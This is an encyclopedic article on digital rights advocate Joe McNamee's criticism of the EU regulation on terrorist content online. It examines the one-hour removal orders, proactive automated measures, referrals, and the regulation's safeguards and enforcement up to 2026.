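# Joe McNamee on automated removal in the EU terrorist content regulation

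## Joe McNamee and the law proposed in 2018

Joe McNamee is a specialist in internet regulation who led European Digital Rights (EDRi), the Brussels association of digital rights groups, from 2009 to 2018. In September 2018, during his last months there, the European Commission proposed a regulation on preventing the dissemination of terrorist content online. The proposal applied to hosting service providers, which are companies or bodies that store material for their users, from large social networks to small forums. McNamee objected that it would give big technology companies more power to scan and delete what people post, without accountability. The EU adopted an amended version in April 2021 as Regulation (EU) 2021/784, which has applied since 7 June 2022.

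### Career and standard for security laws

McNamee worked in the internet industry before he moved into digital rights. He told Rand (2018), in *An Interview with Joe McNamee Executive Director of EDRi*, that he started on the help desk of the online service CompuServe in Britain at the end of 1995, moved to Brussels about two years later, and spent the next 11 or 12 years at a lobbying firm that worked for European internet service providers. According to the Council of Europe's *Speakers' biographies*, he led three Commission-funded research projects in those years and worked on the E-Commerce Directive, the 2000 law that still governed hosts' liability when the Commission drafted its proposal. National digital rights groups had founded EDRi in 2002, and McNamee set up its Brussels office in 2009. After leaving EDRi, he worked as a consultant, then became a policy adviser to a political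 group in the European Parliament.

The interview with Rand appeared on 5 November 2018, eight weeks after the proposal. In it, McNamee accepted that police need tools, but complained that politicians tend to answer each attack with a law meant to reassure the public. He argued that anyone who proposes a surveillance policy should first show that it is "needed, effective, proportionate, and worth the cost" to privacy. He gave the storage of telecommunications data as an example. Investigators mostly want such data within the first three months, he said, quite rarely in the next three, and almost never after six months to a year. Legislators can therefore estimate from actual use how long storage serves a purpose, and weigh that against how much the data reveals about a person. McNamee did not apply the same test to the terrorist content proposal in that interview, though he did complain that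 new terrorism legislation was pushing companies to police speech.

McNamee was blunter in *Joe McNamee moves on from EDRi*, an exit interview with the journalist Jennifer Baker. He told her that the Commission claims to make policy from evidence but "usually does policy-based evidence making". He was discussing an old report on Safe Harbor, an arrangement for sending personal data to the United States. He recalled that the report came out a year late because officials had to rewrite it to suit the policy. Although he worded the charge generally, he was not talking about the terrorist content proposal.

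McNamee did name the 2018 proposal elsewhere in the same conversation. He said it was designed so that it might remain enforceable even if the EU's Court of Justice struck it down, because national law and companies' fear of liability would keep up the pressure. He cited the Data Retention Directive as a precedent. The court annulled it, but most member states kept the national laws they had passed to implement it. The parallel is loose because a directive works through national laws, which can remain in force after it is annulled. A regulation applies directly and so leaves fewer national laws behind, although this one still requires member states to name authorities and set penalties.

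### From voluntary cooperation to a binding law

The Commission began by persuading internet companies to act voluntarily against terrorist content. In December 2015 it launched the EU Internet Forum, where the companies discussed such content with member states and the police agency Europol. Earlier that year, Europol had set up an Internet Referral Unit to search for terrorist content and report it to the hosts. In September 2017 the Commission published a Communication, a policy paper, on illegal content of all kinds. McNamee responded with a signed article, *Commission’s position on tackling illegal content online is contradictory and dangerous*, which closed with a scene from *The Simpsons* in which Homer arrives at the slogan "Can't someone else do it?"

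On 1 March 2018 the European Commission issued the non-binding *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2018/334* (2018). It says that hosts should generally assess a report of terrorist content from an authority or Europol, and remove the content where appropriate, within one hour of receiving the report. They should also take "proactive measures, including by using automated means", to find terrorist content and stop users from reposting removed items. The Commission gave itself three months to judge whether terrorist content also required binding law.

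McNamee's reaction appeared the same day in EDRi's *EU Commission's Recommendation* (2018). He said the Commission was pushing "voluntary" censorship onto the largest internet companies to avoid a law, which would have to face "democratic scrutiny and judicial challenge". He added that the Recommendation gave Facebook and Google a settled role in "regulating the free speech of Europeans", and he called for policy based on reliable data. His complaint about scrutiny was sound for the Recommendation, since Parliament does not vote on recommendations. His account of the Commission's motive was less convincing, because the Recommendation raised the prospect of a binding law, and six months later the Commission proposed one, which Parliament could amend and courts could review.

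The proposal of 12 September 2018 contained three instruments:

- A removal order would oblige a host to remove or block specified terrorist content within one hour, on the instruction of a national "competent authority" that need not be a court.
- A referral would ask a host to check content against its own terms of service, and the host would decide what to do.
- Proactive measures were steps that a host would take without any order, including automated detection, and that the authority could impose if it found the host's own efforts insufficient.

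The Commission set out its reasons in an impact assessment, the study that accompanies a legislative proposal. Its main reason was that voluntary cooperation reached too few companies. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018), Europol had identified more than 150 companies that hosted terrorist content, but when the Commission asked 33 of them for data on their efforts, only 14 replied. The problem had also moved towards small services, with micro, small and unregistered companies receiving 7% of Europol's referrals in 2015 and 68% by 2018. The second reason was speed. British government research had found that supporters of the terrorist group Daesh shared a third of all links to its propaganda within an hour of release and three quarters within four hours. Meyer (2018), in *Here Comes Another EU Law Threatening Google and Facebook With Enormous Fines*, reported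 that Jean-Claude Juncker, then the Commission's president, called that first hour "the critical window in which the greatest damage is done". The Commission also argued that differing national rules on removal burdened companies that operate across borders, and it relied on the EU's powers over the internal market as the legal basis.

However, of the 18 member states whose views on the trend appear in the Commission's own material, twelve reported that terrorist content had decreased, four saw no change and two saw an increase. They attributed the decrease mostly to Daesh's losses and the large companies' voluntary work, but warned that the remaining material was spreading across smaller services. On that evidence, the case for a law depended much more on the companies outside the Forum than on a growing volume of propaganda.

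EDRi's document collection *Terrorist Content Regulation* traces the proposal to its adoption. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, settled its position in December 2018. Parliament asked the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) for an opinion, and the agency identified risks to fundamental rights and suggested further safeguards. Parliament voted its own position on 17 April 2019, shortly before the European elections. The two institutions then negotiated until the winter of 2020–21. The Council adopted the final text in March 2021, and Parliament approved it on 29 April at second reading, without a final vote. EDRi and its allies objected to this in EUbusiness' *European Parliament confirms new online censorship powers* (2021). McNamee had left EDRi more than two years earlier. His comments on the law date from 2018 and concern the Commission's draft.

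### The ban on general monitoring

Part of the argument over that draft concerned a rule in the E-Commerce Directive. The directive protects a host from liability for illegal material that its users post, provided the host acts expeditiously to remove the material once it knows of it. Article 15(1) also bars member states from imposing a general obligation on hosts to monitor what they store, though duties to look for something specific remain possible. The European Commission relied on this distinction. It argued that proactive measures amounted to specific monitoring because they would apply only to companies exposed to terrorist content and would be proportionate to that exposure.

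The wording of the proposal was less firm. Recital 19, one of the explanatory notes that precede the articles of an EU law, said that a decision to impose proactive measures "should not, in principle, lead to" a general obligation to monitor. In EDRi's *Terrorist content regulation* (2018), an article of 21 November whose contribution line names him as the author, McNamee argued that "in principle" can only mean that it should not happen but may. Recital 18 envisaged "reliable technical tools" for identifying new terrorist content, and recital 19 let the authority force technical measures on a host. The text also allowed member states to depart from the ban on general monitoring if they gave "appropriate justification". McNamee concluded that, together, these passages let a state require software to examine every upload and decide whether to allow it.

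The best support for McNamee's reading is that the proposal allowed states to depart from the ban on general monitoring, which would be unnecessary if the measures could never amount to general monitoring. But he went too far in writing that the proposal "explicitly" told states they had this option. The option has to be pieced together from several explanatory notes, and under recital 16 the duty to take proactive measures "should not imply a general monitoring obligation". Legal commentary found the same tension in the draft but did not go as far as McNamee. According to *The European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation*, an article in the law journal *eucrim*, the Commission had chosen the most far-reaching of its options on automated tools, which was hard to reconcile with Court of Justice rulings against systematic filtering for copyright infringements.

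### The dispute over the impact assessment

In the same article McNamee wrote that the impact assessment "fails to provide meaningful justification for the measures", and that its data did not make clear how they would work even in theory. He cited no figures, but two EDRi colleagues, Diego Naranjo and Maryant Fernández Pérez, had cited some a month earlier in EDRi's *EU's flawed arguments on terrorist content give big tech more power* (2018). They wrote that only 6% of respondents to a public consultation had come across terrorist content online, and that the true figure was probably below 2% because about 75% of reports to national hotlines are incorrect. In its June reply to the consultation, EDRi (2018) had already put the share of incorrect hotline reports at 75% or more.

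The 6% came from a telephone survey rather than the public consultation. The survey, the European Commission's *Flash Eurobarometer on illegal content* (2018), covered a representative sample of 33,224 people across the EU. Among respondents aged 15 to 24 the figure was 11%. The consultation was a separate online exercise with 8,961 replies, nearly all from heavy internet users who had chosen to take part, according to the European Commission's *Summary report of the public consultation* (2018). More than 75% of the individuals in the consultation thought the internet safe, a figure that Naranjo and Fernández Pérez also cited, whereas 65% of the people in the telephone survey thought it unsafe.

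Their correction, which would leave 1.5% if three quarters of the 6% were mistaken, has a larger flaw. It applies a share of hotline reports to a share of people in a random sample. The reports come from people who decided to report something, some of them perhaps many times. Hotlines also deal largely with child sexual abuse material, and the rate at which people misjudge that doesn't show how often they misjudge terrorist propaganda. The rate also varies. In 2024, INHOPE hotlines flagged 53.1% of 2.77 million reports as confirmed or suspected abuse material, according to Better Internet for Kids, in a year when mass detection by a single Bulgarian hotline swelled the total.

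The calculation is open to reasonable doubt because people who tell an interviewer that they have seen terrorist content have not applied a legal definition, and some of them will be wrong. Others will have seen recruitment material without recognising it, since, as the European Commission noted, such material is often not violent in the early stages. Nobody measured either error, so the 6% is only the share of people who believe they have seen terrorist content. Even 1.5% of the EU's population would be several million people, and neither figure can be used to determine whether faster removal prevents attacks. McNamee is not on record on either figure.

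The Commission's own procedure better supports McNamee's general verdict. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews impact assessments inside the Commission, discussed a draft in July 2018 and gave a positive opinion with reservations. It found that the draft did not clearly establish an urgent need for EU action or adequately show that the options were proportionate with regard to freedom of expression. McNamee had asked legislators to show four things, including need and proportionality. However, the board was judging an earlier version that did not yet fully reflect the decision to limit the initiative to terrorist content, and the Commission revised the text in response to the opinion.

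Naranjo and Fernández Pérez's argument about timing was also stronger. The Terrorism Directive already required member states to ensure the prompt removal of online incitement to terrorism, and the deadline for putting it into national law passed on 8 September 2018, four days before the new proposal. The Commission therefore proposed the new law before it could know what the directive would achieve.

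### The record of McNamee's views

The November 2018 article is the only text McNamee signed on the proposal itself. The other sources are his remark to Baker about court rulings, the press statement on the March Recommendation, the signed 2017 article, and the more general views he gave to Rand. EDRi published more than twenty posts and press releases on the regulation and related terrorism policy, many after he had left. Colleagues often spoke for the association, including Fernández Pérez on the day of the proposal and Chloé Berthélémy when Parliament approved the law.

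McNamee later worked on a guidance note that bears on the same questions, for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The note deals in general with content moderation, the practice by which companies decide what users may post and see. McNamee was its rapporteur on the Council's committee of experts on freedom of expression and digital technologies, and he wrote the preliminary draft. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2020) records that the experts welcomed the draft in September 2020 and asked for more concrete guidance, a fuller treatment of privacy and a better account of experience with automated tools. In March 2021 they went through the revised note item by item, changed its terminology and structure, agreed the text by consensus and sent it to their steering committee, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2021). The final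 wording is the expert committee's, including where it resembles arguments McNamee had made at EDRi.

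## Removal orders: the one-hour deadline, cross-border reach and appeals

A removal order was the one instrument in the 2018 proposal that left the host no say over a piece of content.

### An order under the 2018 proposal

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) let member states give administrative, law enforcement or judicial authorities the power to issue removal orders, so the police could act without going to a court. If police in one member state found a recruitment video on a small discussion forum whose owner was based in another, they would fill in a standard template with the video's web address, the date and time, the authority's identity, information about redress and a statement of why the video counted as terrorist content. That statement only had to refer to one of the categories in the law's definition. The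 owner could ask for detailed reasons, but the one-hour deadline would keep running.

The police would send the order electronically to the forum's contact point, which the Commission expected to be reachable around the clock. The owner then had one hour from receipt to delete the video or block access to it for users in the EU, and had to report the time of removal. The deadline was suspended only if the owner could not comply for reasons outside their control, or if the order contained manifest errors or too little information to act on. A volunteer who was asleep when the order arrived would have struggled to use the first exception. The proposal did not exempt small companies, because the Commission wanted to prevent terrorists from abusing smaller platforms.

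Member states had to provide for fines of up to 4% of a host's global annual turnover if it systematically missed the deadline. They could also punish a single failure, taking into account its gravity and the host's intent and finances. The maximum fine would have been small for a forum with almost no revenue, but the state that issued the order could also take coercive measures under its own law, such as penalty payments.

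The owner and the user who posted the video could contest the order in the courts of the state that had issued it, which for the forum meant litigating abroad. Kuczerawy (2018), in *The proposed Regulation on preventing the dissemination of terrorist content online*, assumed that any challenge would follow the removal, since the draft gave no procedure for an earlier one. The host had to keep a copy for six months so that it could restore the video if the challenge succeeded. The authority could forbid the host to disclose the order for up to four weeks on public security grounds, so the user might not learn of it for some time. Hosts also had to run a complaints procedure, but it covered only referrals and proactive measures. The authorities of the forum's own country had no role in checking the order.

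### The dispute over the deadline

The Commission gave two reasons for the one-hour limit: terrorist content spreads quickly, and the host would not need time to assess material that an authority had already assessed. Juncker's stronger claim about the first hour does not appear in the proposal. The British figures on Daesh propaganda support acting fast, but they measure time from the material's release, while the deadline ran from the host's receipt of the order. Unless the police found the video, assessed it and sent the order within minutes of the upload, much of the first hour would be gone before the deadline started to run. A deadline that started at upload would fit the figures better, but hosts would then have to find the material themselves, which in practice means filtering.

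The case for a very short deadline is strongest when an attack is still unfolding. FRA gives the example of the 2019 attack in Christchurch, New Zealand, which was streamed on social media and has inspired many other attackers. If an authority learns of such a stream while people are still copying it, it can limit the spread if hosts respond within the hour. The argument is much weaker for an old propaganda text, and some of the practitioners FRA interviewed doubted that every type of terrorist content was equally urgent.

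In his November 2018 article for EDRi, McNamee put one-hour orders first in his list of measures that he thought the impact assessment failed to justify. He did not explain what was wrong with an hour or suggest a longer limit. The Commission's own account of the assessment supports him on this point, because all three policy options in the assessment contained the same one-hour deadline. Comparing them therefore could not show what the EU would lose by allowing four hours or a day. McNamee's complaint in the same article about unaccountable power for big technology companies applies less well to removal orders, because a public authority makes the decision. He is not on record on the choice of authorities, cross-border orders or appeals.

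Kuczerawy, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, supplied the reasoning that McNamee left out, in a paper funded by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. She argued that an hour leaves little time to consider whether an order is valid. She also doubted that a remedy can be effective if removal takes an hour and restoration takes months or years. She acknowledged that orders seemed to address a common concern that private companies are badly placed to judge what is illegal. The Commission's reply, that the host has no need to judge, is reasonable as long as someone else can catch the authority's mistakes quickly, but the 2018 proposal provided nobody to do that.

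The Council of Europe's guidance note *Content Moderation* (2021), which McNamee first drafted and an expert committee revised, similarly tells states that the more urgent a restriction is, the more important it is to ensure accountability for it. It adds that review mechanisms should not become secondary because of time pressure. The note is about moderation by companies, so it applies to binding orders only by analogy.

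### Authorities that are not courts and orders that cross borders

The Commission responded to concerns about police or ministries issuing removal orders by saying that courts could review the orders afterwards. Kuczerawy agreed that courts are best placed to decide between conflicting rights, but pointed out that they may take a long time to reach a final decision. Requiring a judge's approval in advance would avoid the wait for a later ruling, but the order might then arrive too late to limit the content's spread.

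Some member states have since found a compromise in which an external body helps approve orders before they go out. FRA considers this a useful safeguard if the body has enough expertise, capacity and independence. Elsewhere, users depend more on the issuing authority's judgement. FRA found that the authorities applying the law are seldom judicial and differ in their resources and knowledge of fundamental rights.

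These differences matter more when an order crosses a border. The law's definition of terrorist content includes material that incites terrorism by glorifying it, and FRA reports that authorities find it hard to separate glorification from permissible political speech. An authority that reads the definition broadly can therefore order a forum in another country to remove a post that the authorities there would have left up. The guidance note warns that content moderation raises "complex and unresolved issues surrounding jurisdiction" and says states should take the cross-border nature of the internet into account in their regulatory decisions, but it does not propose a rule for deciding which country's view should prevail.

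National governments also raised the question of jurisdiction. In their negotiating position, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (December 2018), they kept every member state's power to send an order to any host, citing urgency, effective implementation and public policy. But they deleted the issuing state's power to take coercive measures against a foreign host and added a procedure for consulting the authority in the host's home state.

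### What the 2021 regulation changed

The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021), kept the deadline and the maximum fine, and most of the safeguards it added apply to them.

| | 2018 proposal | 2021 regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | One hour from receipt | One hour from receipt |
| First order to a host | No advance contact required | Information on procedures and deadlines at least 12 hours before, except in emergencies |
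| Reasons in the order | At least a reference to a category of terrorist content | A sufficiently detailed explanation |
| Check by the host's home state | None | Optional on the authority's own initiative, compulsory on request |
| Secrecy towards the user | Up to four weeks | Up to six weeks, with a possible extension of six more |
| Maximum fine for repeated failure | 4% of global turnover | 4% of global turnover |

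The 12-hour rule would help the small forum only once, because it applies to the first order an authority sends a host. An authority can skip it in an emergency, such as an imminent threat to someone's life. The regulation also lets a host suspend the deadline for "objectively justifiable technical or operational reasons", which is more generous than the 2018 wording. When authorities set penalties, they must consider whether the host is a micro, small or medium-sized enterprise. Only hosts exposed to terrorist content are now expected to be reachable around the clock.

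The most important addition is scrutiny by the home state. If the police unit in the earlier example sent its order today, it would have to send a copy to the competent authority in the forum's country at the same time. That authority could examine the order on its own initiative within 72 hours. The forum's owner could also request an examination within 48 hours of receiving the order, and the user could do so within 48 hours of being informed of it by the forum. The authority would then have to give a reasoned decision within 72 hours of the request. If it found that the order seriously or manifestly infringed the regulation or fundamental rights, the order would lose its legal effect and the forum would have to restore the video immediately, unless its terms of service prohibited the video.

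The video would stay offline throughout. If the owner made the request at the last permitted moment, the process could take five days, which is far shorter than most litigation but long for a post about current events. If the authority kept the user uninformed for the full 12 weeks, the wait would be much longer. The test covers only serious or manifest errors, so a user challenging an order that is wrong on a debatable point would have to go to court. An order from an authority in the host's own country does not go through this procedure.

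The rules on court challenges changed less. Hosts and users can challenge an order in the courts of the state that issued it. If they requested a scrutiny of the order, they can challenge the result in the courts of the state that carried it out. The compulsory complaints procedure still does not cover removal orders. The exclusion makes some sense, because a host cannot overturn an authority's decision, but it denies users the cheapest form of redress. Hosts must make information about a removal available to users, but have to provide the reasons or a copy of the order only if the user asks.

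Two further changes limit what authorities can do. Material published for education, journalism, art or research, or to counter terrorism, does not count as terrorist content. The 2018 draft said only, in an explanatory note, that educational, journalistic and research material should be adequately protected. Authorities still need not be courts, but they must work objectively and may not take instructions from any other body when carrying out their tasks under the law.

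### The use of orders since 2022

Member states issued only 349 removal orders between June 2022 and the end of 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Removal of terrorist content online, Member States have issued 349 removal orders*, with an increase after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, particularly in Germany. Germany alone issued 482 orders in 2024, more than all member states combined had issued in the previous 19 months.

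The number of German removal orders fell to 245 in 2025. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Publication of Transparency Report 2025 on addressing terrorist content online* (2026), from the regulator that shares responsibility for the law with the federal police, attributes the fall to hosts removing more material after a referral, which made an order unnecessary. Most of Germany's orders were cross-border. heise online's *Federal Criminal Police Office* reported that 203 of the 245 went to hosts outside Germany, and that hosts failed to carry out only 0.8%, or about two orders.

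A compliance rate above 99% shows that hosts obey removal orders, but not that the orders were correct, since hosts must obey even orders they think are mistaken. It also does not show how quickly hosts acted. Member states must send removal times to the Commission, along with the number of orders and removed items, but the regulation does not require authorities to publish those times in their annual reports. The Council of Europe guidance note says that the speed and quantity of deletions "do not necessarily indicate the efficiency of measures" and recommends measuring progress towards a concrete policy objective. For this law, the obvious objective is fewer people drawn into terrorism, which is much harder to measure than the number of deleted links.

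FRA's findings also raise doubts about whether orders reach the right hosts. The Commission wanted the law mainly for small services, but authorities send orders to a limited number of hosts, and this selection does not necessarily reflect where terrorist content is found. Some hosts outside the EU have not appointed the required legal representative, some authorities lack a good overview of the hosts in their own country, and many smaller companies know little about the regulation. The vast majority of orders concern jihadist material. Interviewees thought this reflected the main security threat in the EU, but some thought right-wing terrorist content received too little attention.

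### Scrutiny and remedies in practice

FRA did its study at the Commission's request, to inform the official evaluation of the regulation. The study was published on 22 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights published report* (2026). The researchers interviewed 62 experts, including police, counter-terrorism and regulatory officials from selected member states, staff of hosting companies, academics and members of civil society groups. They also did limited desk research on the legal and institutional arrangements in all 27 member states. FRA does not present the results as representative, and some authorities had little experience of the law. The interviews can show where practitioners think orders go wrong, but not how often removals are wrongful.

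The study supports part of Kuczerawy's concern about the deadline. Hosts cannot contest an order before carrying it out, and the risk of penalties gives them a reason to remove content even when they think the authority has made a mistake. Smaller hosts, and those without expertise in fundamental rights, are likely to defer to the authority completely. However, FRA found that authorities were generally aware of the effect on rights and tried to target only clearly terrorist material.

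Authorities have so far made limited use of home-state scrutiny, the main safeguard that the legislators added. FRA found that they were unsure when to examine a foreign order and which criteria to apply. They also risked relying too much on the issuing authority's assessment. FRA wants member states to issue clear guidance and to scrutinise cross-border orders systematically.

Nobody had challenged a removal order in court by the time of FRA's study. This may be because the orders were sound, which would be consistent with the authorities' focus on clear cases, or because going to court is rarely worthwhile. Interviewees described several obstacles: online content loses its relevance quickly, hosts have little motivation to defend a user's post, and the user may have to sue in a foreign country over a removal that nobody properly explained. The evidence does not show how much each explanation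 contributes, but a user whose lawful post an authority had removed by mistake would still face these obstacles.

FRA suggests that the Commission consider letting a host that has a justified concern that the material is not terrorist content challenge an order before removing it. This would address the weakness Kuczerawy identified in 2018. It would also slow some removals, so it would need an exception for emergencies, which the regulation already defines for the 12-hour rule. A simpler proposal is to require hosts to tell users, without waiting for a request, why their content was removed and that they have a right to challenge the removal, except where public security justifies secrecy.

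The regulation required the Commission to evaluate the law by 7 June 2024. The Commission had not finished by February 2026, when it announced that it would conclude the evaluation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced revision of Terrorist Content Online Regulation* (2026). FRA recommends an evaluation once authorities, hosts and users have made sufficient use of all the main parts of the law, especially the right to go to court. That could take a long time if the obstacles its interviewees described are keeping users out of court.

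## Referrals and removal under company rules

Authorities send hosts far more referrals than removal orders. Member states issued more than 3,400 orders between July 2023 and October 2026, but almost 190,000 referrals, or about 56 for every order. The Brussels Times' *EU enforces 3,400 orders to remove terrorist content in crackdown on extremism* (2026) reports these figures from the Commission's evaluation of the law, finished in late November 2026. McNamee's complaint that companies decide what people may say therefore concerns referrals, which authorities use most, although the 2021 regulation barely mentions them.

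### From a flag to a removal

A referral begins when an official finds a suspicious item. At Europol's Internet Referral Unit, an expert assesses it by hand against the offences in the Terrorism Directive, such as public provocation or recruitment. The unit then sends the host the web address and the assessment. According to Europol's *2023 EU Internet Referral Unit Transparency Report* (2025), the unit asks the host to review the item against its own policies and terms of service. The host decides what to do, and referrals "are not enforceable acts". In 2023 the unit found 16,082 items on 133 platforms that it considered suitable for referral.

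The official considers whether the item amounts to a terrorist offence, while the host considers whether it breaks the host's own rules. Suppose the police in the earlier example had sent the forum a referral about the recruitment video instead of an order. If the forum's rules banned violent material, the owner could delete the video on that ground without considering whether it was illegal. The police would have given an opinion on the law, but no public body would have made a binding decision.

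This leaves the user with little to challenge. A removal order is a public decision that a court can overturn, but after a referral the only decision is the forum owner's, which rests on the forum's contract with its users. If the terms allow the removal, the user will probably lose, even if the video was lawful and the police misread it. FRA's *Regulating online terrorist content* (2026) points out that none of the regulation's safeguards apply to referrals, including the duty to inform users and the right to have content restored. Users have to rely on the host's ordinary complaints channels. The Digital Services Act, the EU's general law on online services, has improved those channels by requiring hosts to give reasons when they enforce their terms, but users still cannot contest the police's opinion there.

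Referral units do make mistakes. In 2017, the Belgian and French units asked the Internet Archive, a digital library, to remove a parody of the Daesh magazine *Rumiyah*, according to Chloé Berthélémy's *All Cops Are Blind?* (EDRi, 2019). The Belgian unit said the parody shared Daesh propaganda, and the French unit cited criminal provisions on terrorism and incitement. Berthélémy writes that the flagged pages described the group's decline and suicide bombers who had blown themselves up by accident. One case is weak evidence of how often the units make such mistakes, and the French links also included genuine Daesh propaganda. However, an authority that issues an order may have to defend its reading in court, while a unit that sends a referral does not.

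### McNamee on contracts and state pressure

McNamee set out his general objection when Rand asked him about privatised law enforcement, EDRi's term for states getting companies to restrict speech without a legal decision. He started from a rule common to human rights treaties and national constitutions, that a state may restrict expression only where the law provides for it. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights adds that a restriction must be necessary and proportionate. Companies have more freedom because they can restrict content by contract. McNamee accepted this and described the ban on images of female nipples on Facebook and Instagram as a business decision and "their right". He objected to governments that "coerce or persuade" companies to use their terms of service against content that those governments could not lawfully restrict themselves.

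McNamee gave the example of WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents. He said government pressure had led companies to withdraw their services, so the site temporarily lost its domain name and web hosting. He argued that the government could not have done this directly "but found an indirect way". He then asked how much pressure a state can put on a company before the state breaches, "in spirit if not in letter", its own duty to restrict speech only by law, but he did not propose a threshold.

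The WikiLeaks example shows how pressure can replace a legal order, but it fits referrals poorly. McNamee says the government had no power to shut WikiLeaks down, whereas European states can ban terrorist recruitment and incitement. Since 2022 their authorities have also been able to order the removal of such material within an hour, so if the recruitment video is clearly illegal, an order can achieve everything a referral can.

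McNamee's argument is much stronger for material that a company's terms prohibit but the legal definition does not cover. Some of the officials FRA interviewed liked referrals because a host may remove a referred item that it does not consider terrorist content. Europol's unit also refers material about migrant smuggling when member states ask it to. In November 2026 it coordinated an operation in which 16 countries flagged more than 9,000 links on 47 platforms, according to The Brussels Times' *Violent role-playing in games flagged as tool for terrorism, Europol informs* (2026). The operation targeted communities that recreate terrorist organisations inside video games, sometimes by re-enacting attacks. Some of this material may be propaganda that an authority could order a host to remove. The rest can be referred without deciding whether it is illegal.

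In his November 2018 article for EDRi, McNamee described referrals as an "arbitrary system" for content that officials had designated as "potentially dangerous (but not illegal)". "Not illegal" is an overstatement, because Europol refers items that its experts think constitute terrorist offences, and many of them probably do. He could accurately have said that nobody has established whether they are illegal. He was right that the host decides on the basis of its terms of service "and not the law".

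The Council of Europe guidance note on content moderation comes closer to answering the question McNamee left open. It places companies' decisions on a "wide continuum", from fully independent ones to those that result directly from state pressure by non-legal means. The extent of a state's involvement affects the scope of its human rights obligations, so a referral unit cannot avoid all responsibility by pointing out that the host made the decision. The note also says states should make clear the nature and extent of their involvement. It gives no method for measuring that involvement, so a polite email from the police could be placed almost anywhere on the continuum.

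### How free hosts are to refuse

Officials defend referrals mainly on practical grounds. Most of the officials FRA interviewed use referrals as their first choice, and said hosts usually act within 24 hours. A referral takes less work than an order, which needs a statement of reasons and, in some countries, another body's approval. Half of the interviewees from hosting companies also preferred referrals, and said the formality of orders slowed them down. A small forum may have nobody who can read Arabic or recognise an extremist group's symbols, so a specialist's assessment is useful, particularly when it comes without a one-hour deadline. McNamee accepted that companies may set their own rules, and if they may, it is hard to see why they should ignore a breach because the police noticed it first.

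These are good arguments as long as the host can refuse a referral. Daphne Keller, a legal scholar, explained in a March 2019 analysis for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society why many hosts would not feel able to. A host that rejected a referral risked receiving an order. Under the drafts of the time, one order, or several in some versions, would oblige a host without content filters to build them, report on its filtering every year, and change its product if the authority was dissatisfied. A host could avoid these obligations by accepting every referral, even if it had to stretch its terms of service to cover posts it had previously allowed.

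Keller also expected the effects to reach users in other countries. Large platforms typically remove content that breaks their terms everywhere, but block content that breaks only a national law for users in that country. She gave the example of a news interview with a former member of a terrorist organisation, which authorities in Hungary and Sweden might judge differently. If a platform changed its terms to satisfy the stricter authority, users in both countries would lose the interview. Few small companies could afford to refuse and then fight an order in court, so Facebook and YouTube would in effect choose which disputes about speech reached a judge.

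The final law made refusal less risky for hosts than Keller feared. An authority can still require specific measures from a host that has received two or more removal orders, but the law does not oblige the host to use automated tools. Even so, a number of FRA's interviewees, including officials, thought hosts had become more responsive to referrals since the regulation took effect. Several officials saw this as a benefit, and one said the regulation was meant to get hosts used to removing content after a referral. An interviewee from civil society or academia described the result as voluntary cooperation with "the big stick being waved".

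FRA notes that hosts may also have become more responsive because they know more about terrorist content and moderate it better. The German regulator said orders fell in 2025 because hosts were removing more content after referrals, which is compatible with either account. The interviews support Keller's view of the incentive, but they do not show how many referrals hosts reject, so they cannot confirm her prediction that hosts would accept every referral.

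Fear of liability also pushes hosts to comply, because a host can lose its legal protection if it knows about illegal material and does not remove it. When the French police sent the Internet Archive the link to the genuine propaganda, they added that the Archive now knew about it. According to EDRi, the Commission had not said clearly whether a referral creates such knowledge, so the Archive could not tell whether refusing risked a penalty. The Council of Europe note says that notices from "trusted flaggers", specialised organisations whose reports a company treats as more reliable, should not count as actual knowledge of illegality. Applying the same rule to referral units would make it safer for a host to refuse when it disagrees with the police.

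### Parliament's deletion and its effect

The 2018 proposal would have required hosts to assess referrals quickly, and would have let users complain if hosts removed their content as a result. Parliament's internal market committee proposed deleting referrals from the law, which EDRi welcomed. Other critics wanted to keep them, with clear rules on when an authority should use a referral and when an order. Parliament deleted them in its April 2019 position, and the final text has no article on referrals. Recital 40 only describes them as an effective way to alert hosts to content, and leaves them available to authorities.

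The deletion removed the duty to assess referrals, but also the safeguards that would have come with it. Authorities kept sending referrals. According to Europol, member states sent 35,164 referrals and 329 orders through its transmission platform, PERCI, in the platform's first six months, the second half of 2023. That was about 107 referrals for every order, so orders have since become relatively more common, though they are still rare.

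FRA found that most member states rely on referrals and keep removal orders for urgent cases or for hosts that ignore referrals, while others use only one of the two. Some officials said their national law gave them no basis for sending referrals. As a result, one country's authority may order a host to remove a post while another's only asks the host to review a similar one. Civil society and academic interviewees, and some from hosts, considered this lack of clarity a major problem.

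It is also hard to check how well referrals work. Member states must publish basic figures on removal orders but need not publish anything on referrals. The consultancy Ecorys (2026) evaluated the Dutch law implementing the regulation and found no evidence of excessive removal of lawful content. This is some reassurance about the Netherlands, but the evaluation was not a study of referrals. Estimating wrongful removals would require a sample of referred items, the hosts' decisions and an independent legal assessment of each item.

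### Whether removals would outlast the law

McNamee predicted to Baker that the law would keep its effect even after the Court of Justice struck it down. This prediction depends partly on how referrals work. Baker had asked whether the EU might make a habit of rushing laws through and leaving the courts to test them. McNamee replied that the situation was "significantly worse than that". He said the Commission had decided not to act against the member states that kept their data retention laws after the court struck down the underlying directive. He expected the terrorist content law and the Copyright Directive, then under negotiation, to leave enough "levers in national law" and enough worry about liability to have a similar effect.

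The comparison suits the Copyright Directive better, because national laws passed under a directive remain until a legislature repeals them or a court sets them aside. If the court struck down the 2021 regulation, which applies directly, authorities would lose the power to issue removal orders under it, and hosts would no longer have to meet its one-hour deadline. National provisions on fines might remain law, but the duty they enforce would no longer exist. The court can keep parts of an annulled act in force temporarily, but legislators cannot count on it to do so.

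A member state could replace the lost power with a national law, but that law would have to withstand domestic legal review. France had passed a one-hour rule for terrorist content before the EU did, and its Constitutional Council struck the rule down in June 2020. In November 2023, civil society groups including La Quadrature du Net also challenged the French law implementing the EU regulation before the Council of State, the highest administrative court. The case was still pending when FRA completed its study.

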